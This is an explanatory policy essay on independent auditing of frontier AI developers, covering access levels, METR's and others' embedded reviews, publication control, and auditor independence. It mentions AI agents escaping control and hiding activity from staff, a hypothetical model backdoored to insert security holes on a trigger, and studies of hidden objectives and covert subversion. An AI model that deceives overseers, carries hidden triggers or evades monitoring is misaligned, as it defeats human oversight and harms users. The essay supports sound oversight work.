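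METR and Redwood could ask OpenAI for more transcripts, but they had no power to compel evidence. They also had no duty to publish. OpenAI could remove non-public details, and for its October review METR accepted terms that let Anthropic veto publication entirely, although Anthropic didn't do so.

METR is a private nonprofit, so it comes closest to an accident board's independence from the regulator. But according to The Decoder, it gives technical support to the European AI Office and works with AISI. It would be in an awkward position if it had to investigate whether either had missed a warning. AISI's position is worse, because it wrote the report on the accident in its own test.

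Common Dreams quotes two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who want a federal body that could compel documents and testimony, examine the AI systems involved and bring in specialists such as METR. They argue that no existing agency has both the mandate and the expertise. Congress has so far relied mostly on letters. Blumenthal asked OpenAI for a list of every incident in which its agents had escaped, and Senator Josh Hawley sent 16 questions ahead of a planned subcommittee investigation, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. A company doesn't have to answer a senator's letter, though a committee can follow it with a subpoena.

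Legal power has limits too, because a subpoena can get investigators files but can't make engineers willing to explain them. OpenAI's staff answered questions, assembled new datasets and raised the limit on the investigators' use of Sol tenfold. California says its subpoenas produced little beyond public material, which OpenAI disputes.

A company that expects a lawsuit has reason to cooperate less with investigators. American law eases this problem for the NTSB by barring its reports as evidence in suits for damages, and an AI board would probably need a similar rule. The board would also have to work quickly. The NTSB often takes a year or more to issue a final report, and by then a developer may have replaced the model. But it usually issues a preliminary report within about a month, which is roughly how long the inquiry at OpenAI took.

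### What would settle the dispute

Nobody has yet compared what a developer volunteered after an incident with what it had to hand over. California's suit may allow the first such comparison, if the court orders OpenAI to produce its records of the breach and makes enough of them public. The most useful records would be the transcripts from before July 7 and after July 13, and staff messages about when people first noticed the agents' message boards. If these matched the reports of August 26, it would be much harder to argue that an invited inquiry can't be trusted. Evidence that agents had deceived OpenAI's staff for months, or that managers had known and done nothing, would be a strong argument for an accident board.

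The case could also end in a settlement that keeps the records sealed. A judge or regulator could run a cheaper test without a lawsuit by having an expert draw a random sample from all of a developer's records of an incident and count how many of the sampled records the invited investigators had received. Wijk and colleagues did this with 100 messages and got about 1,200 more transcripts as a result.

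## How much access reviewers get inside a company

Reviewers can ask for missing records only if they suspect the records exist. The team that examined the Hugging Face breach could check its transcripts against a message board, but most reviewers have no such second source. AI companies prefer to show outsiders only what they need to answer an agreed question. But many evaluators want to see roughly what an employee sees, because the worst problem may be one nobody thought to put in the agreement.

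### From queries to staff

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors can't audit a model rigorously with only black-box access, which lets them send requests to the model and read its answers. White-box access lets them inspect and alter the model's inner workings, including its weights, and grey-box access lets them do part of that. Outside-the-box access covers material outside the model, such as the training data, the code and the results of the company's own tests.

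Suppose a model writes safe software unless a request mentions a particular airline by name, in which case it adds a security hole. Nobody at the company that developed the model knows it does this.

An auditor with black-box access will find the hole only if she happens to mention the airline. She can send 10,000 other requests, get a sound program each time and conclude that the model is safe. She also can't study the model apart from the filters around it. If her dangerous requests are refused, she may think the model refused them when a filter did, and the company could switch that filter off the next day.

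She learns more if she can read the model's full written reasoning, which developers often hide from customers or replace with a summary. Just before the model adds the hole, its reasoning might mention that the request comes from the airline. This only works if the model writes that down.

With access to the weights, a reviewer can calculate how small changes to a request would affect the answer, and use this to search for requests that produce bad code. She can also train the model a little further to see whether it has abilities it doesn't normally show. The company can let her do this work on its own machines, so she doesn't need her own copy of the model. But the methods for interpreting a model's internal activity are still immature, so finding nothing with them doesn't prove much.

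She might find the answer fastest in the training records. She could search them for the airline's name and find a batch of poisoned examples. She could also use them to compare the tests the company ran with those it published. This works only if the company kept the records and lets her choose what to search for.

Employees know things that nobody wrote down. An engineer might remember that one batch of data came from an unusual supplier. "They help you find your blind spots," says Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

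More access to a model doesn't always give reviewers more access to the company. A reviewer with only Claude's complete weights wouldn't have found the gap in Anthropic's biological weapons filters, because it came from a setting outside the model.

Some experimental evidence suggests that queries aren't enough. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send queries, failed. This fits the argument of Casper and colleagues well, but only one team was limited to queries, so its failure could also have been due to bad luck or a weaker team.

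### What documents can show

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are a good guide to how much access to documents an outside reviewer gets. For its review of the report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR received the unredacted text and a draft of an internal critique. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR (2026).

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, but it found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence was available to anyone, and METR wouldn't have had it for an unreleased model.

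A reviewer with access to documents can also reject the company's argument. METR concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its own conclusion. One reason was that Anthropic relied on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey's sample size and wording made it weak evidence about the overall risk. This criticism is useful, but a reviewer who can only read documents can't run a better survey.

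### METR's pilot with four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a deeper review of the danger from misalignment in AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw reasoning. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI, and how quickly progress was happening.

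METR examined each of the four companies as a whole, so it didn't have to wait for a product launch. It wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote one public report about all four.

The companies had no right to approve that public report, which was an improvement on some earlier agreements that had required METR to submit its evaluations for approval. The companies received a draft a week before the planned publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

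However, any company could withdraw from the pilot without public notice until it had approved facts for publication. If Meta had disliked its private report, it could have withdrawn, and readers would have seen a report on three companies without learning that there had been a fourth. All four stayed, so this didn't directly distort the result. But an evaluator who knows that a company can withdraw this way has a reason to be lenient.

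METR admits that its need for good working relationships affected the work. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and mentioned redactions in the public report only if it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't firmly defend and didn't need for its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

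That last choice probably hurt the public the most, since people want to know which of the four companies is taking the biggest risks. METR stands by its conclusions and says no redaction removed anything important to them, except where the report notes otherwise. It also says the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability. One reader commented under the report that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That is hard to dispute as long as the companies can leave whenever they want.

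### The October talks about editorial control

In September, Amodei wanted evaluators to report key findings "without editorial control," and a few days later OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence." Both seemed to accept that evaluators should decide what to publish. Yet on October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people who spoke to Reuters.

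The companies worried that evaluators working in their offices would take trade secrets to competitors. One measure under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators work. Another was to bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at a second at the same time.

The worry is reasonable because evaluators work with several competing companies, and outside groups can have security problems. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, which limit who inside the organization knows what.

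Barring an evaluator from working at two companies at once would reduce the risk of leaks without stopping her from finding problems, although it would worsen the shortage of evaluators. Having an employee watch her would do more damage, because an engineer is unlikely to describe his manager's mistakes while another employee listens. This is presumably why METR asks for private interviews with staff in its own proposal, published on October 14.

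The companies dispute parts of this story. Anthropic told Reuters that it was inaccurate to describe all of its discussions as seeking significant control, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by new firms until the two sides had built a working relationship. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to remove confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

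A company that can't veto a report can still weaken it by removing evidence. To explain why a model is dangerous, an evaluator may need details of its training that the company regards as a trade secret. Reuters has seen a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are normal in the technology industry, but most technology contracts don't concern dangers to the public.

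Anthropic redacted an entire incident from its August risk report. Its own model, in a review of the report, described the incident as among the most informative about alignment. The Next Web reports that the model also said Anthropic could have published a less detailed version. Readers can't judge whether the model was right. An outside evaluator who had seen the redacted account could at least tell them whether the redaction seemed justified.

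### Six evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had given six METR employees this kind of access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they have office space, company computers and internal systems roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic employees can share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk.

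METR's team can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture (their internal design). According to Clubic, Anthropic fears leaks about the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but it generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Other METR researchers can't see the team's work, even if they are working with Anthropic on something else.

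Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios modelos de IA* (2026).

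This last right makes the arrangement much stronger, because if Anthropic removed an embarrassing passage by calling it a trade secret, METR could tell the public that it disagreed. Readers might still not learn what happened, but Anthropic would have to explain itself.

METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic has three tiers:

- In the lowest tier, evaluators conduct narrow investigations with whatever access Anthropic grants, and need its approval to publish.
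- In the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can criticize.
- In the highest tier, they have similar publication rights and access like an employee's.

SecureBio is in the lowest access tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterward. Anthropic is also working out an arrangement with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and has begun talks with Hugging Face.

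It makes sense to test a new evaluator's discretion before giving her full access. But Anthropic decides whether she moves up a tier, even if her first report is very critical. The employee-level access in the headline doesn't apply to every review METR does. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, which came out five days after the announcement.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own program on November 16. It signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study the behavior or inner workings of AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors may receive source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models from different points in training, depending on what each assessment needs.

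Apollo has six people working within OpenAI for four months. It will look into whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. OpenAI has turned this into four claims for Apollo to assess, which Mowshowitz quotes:

- training didn't reward models for subverting their developer's intentions
- demanding tests don't bring out such behavior
- models haven't tried it during internal use
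- if a model did try it, its reasoning would be detectable

METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. Within that run and the agreed access, METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments. OpenAI acknowledges that this assessment is narrower than the survey METR proposed in October. A second assessment, on monitoring, depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope.

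Transluce has six weeks to judge whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough and broad enough. Goodfire will monitor training runs and correct undesired behavior, using its tools for studying a model's internal activity. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it looks more like technical help than supervision.

The rules for Apollo's conversations with OpenAI employees are quite restrictive. OpenAI approves in advance a list of staff members Apollo can talk to. If an employee who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, its assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

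Suppose an engineer on the list tells Apollo that her team skipped a safety test. Apollo can't publish that unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Requiring some confirmation is fair, since employees can be mistaken, and the right to report a refusal is valuable. But a colleague who isn't on the list can't back up her account without OpenAI finding out.

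The table compares the arrangements as press reports and the companies' own statements describe them.

| Company and evaluator | Duration | Scope | Staff and internal messages | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | No end date given in press reports | The company's risks, incidents and safety practices | Staff can share information as with a colleague; systems similar to those of Anthropic's risk teams | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can criticize |
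| Anthropic: SecureBio | One review, which may lead to more | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Only what Anthropic grants | Anthropic must approve |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Four months | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Approved staff; no Slack | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
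| OpenAI: METR | Not given | One large training run; perhaps monitoring later | No staff interviews listed; no Slack | Findings published after redaction |
| OpenAI: Transluce | Six weeks, with about eight more planned in early 2027 | The quality and coverage of alignment tests | Approved researchers; no Slack | Can't publish results about internal-only models |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | Not given | Monitoring and correcting models during training | No staff interviews listed; no Slack | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

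OpenAI's employees talk to one another on Slack, a messaging system. A polished safety document may leave out an argument its writers had there the week before, and an assessor who sees only the document won't know that anyone objected.

### Did OpenAI keep its pledge?

Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but the agreements don't provide it. Von Arx asked people to imagine being an employee who has no Slack and may discuss company information only with approved coworkers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessment teams, and that it sets different terms for each organization. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but the article's description of the restrictions largely matches what OpenAI and Apollo have published.

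Some of the sharpest criticism comes from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for outsiders investigating the Hugging Face breach, called Altman's promise of access "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning. Mikita Balesni says that in the week he left, he watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements to their access. Altman had already promised the access, and when Balesni asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", nobody had a good answer.

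According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI said it fired three researchers for inappropriately sharing information in an outside safety collaboration. The researchers have reason to be angry, though the company may have been justified in firing them. Either way, employees now have good reason to be careful about what they tell an assessor.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and they have a process for getting OpenAI to confirm what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

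Nobody has agreed on a standard for reviewers' access, but drafts existed. In October, METR proposed that reviewers get access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. In a September open letter that now has more than 200 signatures, evaluators called for broad access, control over findings and protection from retaliation. OpenAI had also known about its chief executive's promise since September.

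A better defense of OpenAI's terms is that four groups with narrow assignments may learn more about particular dangers than one small group with permission to look anywhere. METR can study the chosen training run in detail, and Transluce can concentrate on the quality of the tests. Even Mowshowitz thinks the four assessors are good choices and their investigations are valuable.

OpenAI chose what the four assessments cover, which weakens this defense. Mowshowitz notes that none of them checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. The claims that models haven't attempted subversion and that managers act on warnings about it are both worth testing.

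### Are METR's evaluators like bank examiners?

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. A big bank knows its risks better than any outsider, so an examiner who works there every day is more likely to spot trouble before it hurts the public. Anthropic admits that the comparison isn't perfect.

The biggest difference is that bank examiners have legal powers. In the United States, the examiners of national banks can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Obstructing them is a federal crime. A bank can give regulators legally privileged documents without losing the right to withhold them from everyone else, whereas Anthropic withholds such documents from METR. If examiners find a serious problem, their agency can order changes, impose fines and remove managers.

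METR can't do any of this. Anthropic let METR's team in voluntarily, and METR's strongest sanction is to publish a critical report or say that Anthropic withheld something important.

The team's small size is another problem. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience. He expects six people at Anthropic to use most of their capacity just keeping up with the documents. That seems likely, so broad access could give a false impression of thoroughness. It would help if METR stated in its reports what the team didn't have time to read.

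METR has far less power than bank supervisors, but its arrangement could serve the public better in one respect, because METR can publish its findings. Bank examination reports are confidential, and a bank generally can't publish its own. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, according to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure. The supervisors had access and legal powers but didn't act forcefully enough, and the public couldn't press them to act on findings it had never seen.

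### Testing whether the extra access is worth it

METR could provide some of the missing evidence, since it now works under three sets of terms. It has reviewed an Anthropic report from documents alone, is assessing one training run at OpenAI, and has a team with employee-level access at Anthropic. For each important finding, it could state the minimum access needed to discover it.

If many of the findings came from chance conversations or records nobody had thought to offer, OpenAI's terms would look much too narrow. If documents and a few approved interviews would usually have been enough, companies would have a good argument for limiting access to reduce the risk of leaks. Comparing the two companies would be less useful, since METR might find more at Anthropic simply because Anthropic had more problems.

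A fairer test would put two teams inside the same company, one with access like an employee's and the other with a package like Apollo's. Someone neither team reports to could plant a dozen harmless faults, such as a log that stopped recording or a test result that differs from the published one. The test would need several pairs of teams, since one bad team could otherwise decide the result, and it would be weak evidence about faults much harder to find than the planted ones.

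The argument over whether assessors should see Slack messages would be easier to settle. After its four-month assessment, Apollo could write down its conclusions, and OpenAI could then let it read a random sample of messages from the teams it had assessed. If Apollo had to change an important conclusion, future assessors would have a strong case for seeing the messages from the start.

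## Whether a reviewer can be independent of the company it reviews

A reviewer who can read every message on a company's Slack is of little use if she is afraid to report what she finds. She may depend on the company for her fees, her next assignment or permission to come back. Defenders of company-chosen reviewers reply that she also depends on her reputation, because nobody trusts a reviewer with a history of lying. Both pressures exist, and which is stronger depends largely on how much money she could lose by displeasing the company and how much by damaging her reputation.

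### What an honest report can cost

Suppose an auditing firm makes $2 million a year from examining one AI developer and expects to keep the client for five more years. The firm then discovers that the developer's filters against hacking don't work. If it reports this, it has a 50% chance of losing the client. Reporting the failure would therefore cost the firm $5 million on average, half of the $10 million it expected to make.

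The firm could write that the filters are fine. Suppose a false report has a 5% chance of coming to light, which would cost the firm $40 million in fines and lost clients. The average cost of lying is 5% of $40 million, or $2 million, so the firm comes out $3 million ahead by lying. Honesty pays only if:

chance of discovery × penalty > chance of losing the client × value of the client

With these numbers, the chance of discovery would have to be above 12.5%.

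Few auditors would make this calculation deliberately. An auditor who likes her client is more likely to accept a weak excuse, leave out a finding that would be hard to prove, or call a broken filter "an area for improvement."

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in Gujarat, India, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

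Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits in three different seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the regulator. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could take away a dishonest auditor's certificate. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

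The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half of them, which the researchers picked at random, got a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
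- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the engineers repeated readings at some of those plants too, so the researchers could see how often the auditors there were wrong.

The auditors' readings were wrong very often, and nearly always in the plant's favor. For airborne particles, the auditors reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59% above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

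The new system cut these false readings by about 80%. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the plants that hadn't chosen them, so the improvement didn't come only from better firms signing up. This also weakens the argument that concern for their reputation keeps auditors honest, because auditors have a reputation among clients as well as with the public. Duflo and colleagues point out that under the old system, a reputation for leniency could bring a firm more work.

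Plants under the new system also polluted less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The fall was mainly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because plants cleaned up when an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was only slightly over.

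The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they hadn't randomized that part. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the engineers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300.

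### What would work for AI

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy, since paying auditors from a fund requires no knowledge of AI. Repeating a fifth of the tests should also work. In one way it would be easier than in Gujarat, because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model for a second team to test, whereas a factory's emissions can change between visits.

Random assignment is harder in frontier AI because there are so few developers and qualified reviewers. In the first year of the experiment, 42 auditing firms were working at the plants. There are only about five frontier developers, and perhaps two or three groups that can properly test a model's knowledge of biological weapons. A reviewer also needs time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in fields where this learning is expensive.

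The accuracy bonus could do harm. A wastewater sample has a correct reading, but nobody knows the correct probability that a model will escape its developer's control. A bonus would reward the auditor for agreeing with the second team, even if both were wrong. The bonus might still be useful for checking plain facts, such as whether a filter was running on every platform.

The comparison is weakest on skill. Gujarat's auditors knew how to measure pollution but often chose not to report it. Better incentives won't fix weak tests or stop a model from recognizing that it is being tested, so even an honest AI evaluator can approve a dangerous model.

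Gujarat's regulator could also have a plant's electricity cut off. In Illinois, an audit that finds problems has no automatic consequence, so adopting Gujarat's auditing reforms there might produce honest reports without changing what developers do.

### Enron's auditor and Boeing's inspectors

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when it audited Enron, an American energy company that was hiding its losses. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, such as consulting. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) argue in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it didn't want to upset such a valuable client. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen, which had shredded Enron documents, collapsed the next year.

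Andersen had a famous name to protect, and it still failed as Enron's auditor. One explanation is that the partners who served Enron benefited directly from keeping the client, while the whole firm shared the risk to its reputation. The same could happen at a large consulting company that evaluates AI.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, made the lead partner on each audit step aside after five years, and created the oversight board that Brundage and colleagues want to imitate for AI. But it let companies keep choosing and paying their auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, wanted companies to change auditing firms regularly. Congress didn't adopt the idea.

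The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, while their bosses wanted the plane finished. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the employees who answered reported possible undue pressure, according to the House transportation committee's 2020 report. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that relied on a single sensor had repeatedly pushed the nose down.

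Pressure on the inspectors was only one of several causes, but Congress thought it serious enough to forbid managers from interfering with these employees and to require the aviation agency to approve each new inspector.

METR's six evaluators at Anthropic also work in the company's offices, but METR employs them, so an Anthropic manager can't deny them a promotion. That is a big improvement on Boeing's arrangement.

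### Who pays the AI evaluators

METR charges AI developers no fees, so none of them can threaten its budget by canceling a contract. It accepts no money from AI companies or their executives, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. In August 2026, METR announced that donors had committed about $71 million over the previous six months, CNBC (2026) reports. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

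A developer can threaten to withhold access even from a reviewer it doesn't pay. METR can't examine an unreleased model without an invitation, and donors might lose interest in an evaluator that no company gives access to. The terms of access can also be restrictive, even without payment. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text.

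David Sacks and other critics question METR's independence for a different reason, its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. It's a fair question, since a donor with Anthropic shares could lose money if METR published a damaging report. METR could help by disclosing which of its large donors have stakes in AI companies. So far, it has given some reason to trust it by publicly rejecting Anthropic's argument about automated research in the February risk report. Sacks prefers that companies manage safety risks themselves, which would leave the judgment to people with much closer ties to those companies.

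Accenture has a more obvious conflict of interest. On September 18, Anthropic announced that Faculty, Accenture's AI business, would evaluate its models from inside Anthropic. Anthropic is paying for this work directly because it considers the work urgent, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Tom's Guide points out that Anthropic and Accenture had announced a partnership in December 2025, which includes a business group they operate together. If Faculty's evaluators found that Claude was dangerous, they would have to report this about a product made by one of Accenture's business partners.

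Accenture is a very large company with many other clients, so losing Anthropic's business would hurt it less than it would hurt a small evaluator. But size does not guarantee independence, since Andersen was large too. Anthropic itself says that in the long term, the money for reviews should come from "pooled or government sources."

The open letter on embedded evaluators, whose signers include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, came out on the same day as the Accenture announcement. AFP quotes the letter's minimum conditions for independence: frontier companies shouldn't own or govern an evaluator, and the evaluator shouldn't do other significant business with them or accept any reward that depends on its findings.

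These conditions don't forbid ordinary fees, so Anthropic could pay Accenture for an evaluation. Their joint business group is much harder to reconcile with the ban on other significant business.

The conditions also don't protect the reviewer's future work, because a company can sign a contract that pays the same fee for any verdict while quietly planning to hire someone else next time. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor with an unfavorable report has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?"

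A ban on working inside two AI companies at once would make this worse, because a small evaluator might then depend on one company for all its embedded work. Koivula and Tlaie warn against this kind of reliance. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that such a ban was under discussion in October.

Goodfire has another kind of conflict at OpenAI. It will help correct the behavior of OpenAI's models during training, so if it later judged whether they were safe, it would be judging its own work. OpenAI should get that judgment from someone else.

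### The dismissals at OpenAI

A company can also weaken a reviewer by punishing the employees who talk to her. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed around the start of October 2026, accuse it of doing this. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

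Korbak, the company's technical contact for that inquiry, says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI really fired him because he had spent months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

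Balesni says OpenAI told him in his exit call that he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He took this as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property, which he denies doing. Wang wrote that they weren't the first people OpenAI had pushed out under suspicious circumstances.

OpenAI says an internal investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on sensitive information. It also claims to have found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" that they published on October 8, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. OpenAI says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organization, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety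 Researchers*.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI keeps the details of employment matters private. The company may have had good evidence against all three, or it may have applied a vague rule more strictly to people who had become a nuisance.

The former employees feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR, but in November it signed METR as one of its four assessors. Their other main fear, that colleagues would stop talking to outsiders, is harder to check. In a post quoted by CNBC, Balesni said his former colleagues worried about searches of their personal phones for messages to him and to third parties.

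Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the three employees, an engineer who doesn't know what they did can't know which conversations are safe. OpenAI could explain the rule with a few invented examples and keep the three cases private. California's whistleblower law may not help this engineer much, since it mainly protects people who go to their employer or a regulator, and METR is neither. A contract between the company and the evaluator could protect employees by listing what they may discuss and letting an outside arbitrator review any punishment for discussing it.

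### Comparing the remedies

The invented auditing firm is useful for comparing proposals to make reviewers more independent. At the start, the firm would lose $5 million by being honest and $2 million by lying.

| Change | Average cost of an honest bad report | Average cost of a false good report |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5 million | $2 million |
| A pooled fund pays, but the developer still chooses the auditor | $5 million | $2 million |
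| A public body assigns and pays the auditor | $0 | $2 million |
| The developer can't dismiss the auditor for three years | $2 million | $2 million |
| The firm also earns $3 million a year from consulting for the developer | $12.5 million | $2 million |
| Re-checks raise the chance of discovery to 20% | $5 million | $8 million |
| Liability raises the penalty to $120 million | $5 million | $6 million |

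Pooling levies from AI companies changes nothing in this example unless the developer can also no longer choose its auditor. Koivula and Tlaie therefore want their proposed fund to choose the assessors as well as pay them. Leading AI companies would each contribute perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10–50 million. Five such companies could provide $50–250 million, a lot compared with METR's $71 million.

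Koivula and Tlaie suggest starting the fund through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, with an independent nonprofit in charge. But companies could stop contributing after an embarrassing report. A compulsory levy would solve this, and publicly traded American companies already pay one to fund the board that oversees their auditors. Capital spending may be a poor basis for the levy, though, since a developer that rents its computers could pay very little.

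Having a public body assign the reviewer removes the reviewer's fear of losing the client, but only if the public body welcomes bad news. An official could also send a hostile reviewer to a company that the president dislikes. Drawing names at random from a list of qualified reviewers would make it harder to choose a lenient or hostile one. The developer should be able to object to a reviewer with a serious conflict of interest, such as a contract with its main competitor, but not to one just for having criticized it.

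Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that helped draft the FRONTIER Act's provisions on licensed verifiers. He told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who rely on AI companies for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff." Licensing doesn't fully remove that temptation if the developer still chooses which licensed verifier reviews it.

A guaranteed fixed term protects an auditor who finds something bad in her first year. In the example, she can lose only the two years of work she expected after the term ended. Near the end of a term, she has to worry about renewal again, so a single term without renewal is better. But Gujarat's old three-year limit didn't stop the false reports. A plant could replace one lenient auditor with another, and the departing auditor could look for a new client who valued leniency, so somebody other than the company has to choose the successor.

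Banning reviewers from consulting for the companies they review would bring what an honest report costs the reviewer, as shown in the table, back from $12.5 million to $5 million. It would also disqualify some of the big firms with enough staff to do large audits. Koivula and Tlaie note that assessors may later take jobs at the companies they assessed. A waiting period of a year or two would reduce the temptation to go easy on a future employer, though some good people would refuse to become assessors on those terms.

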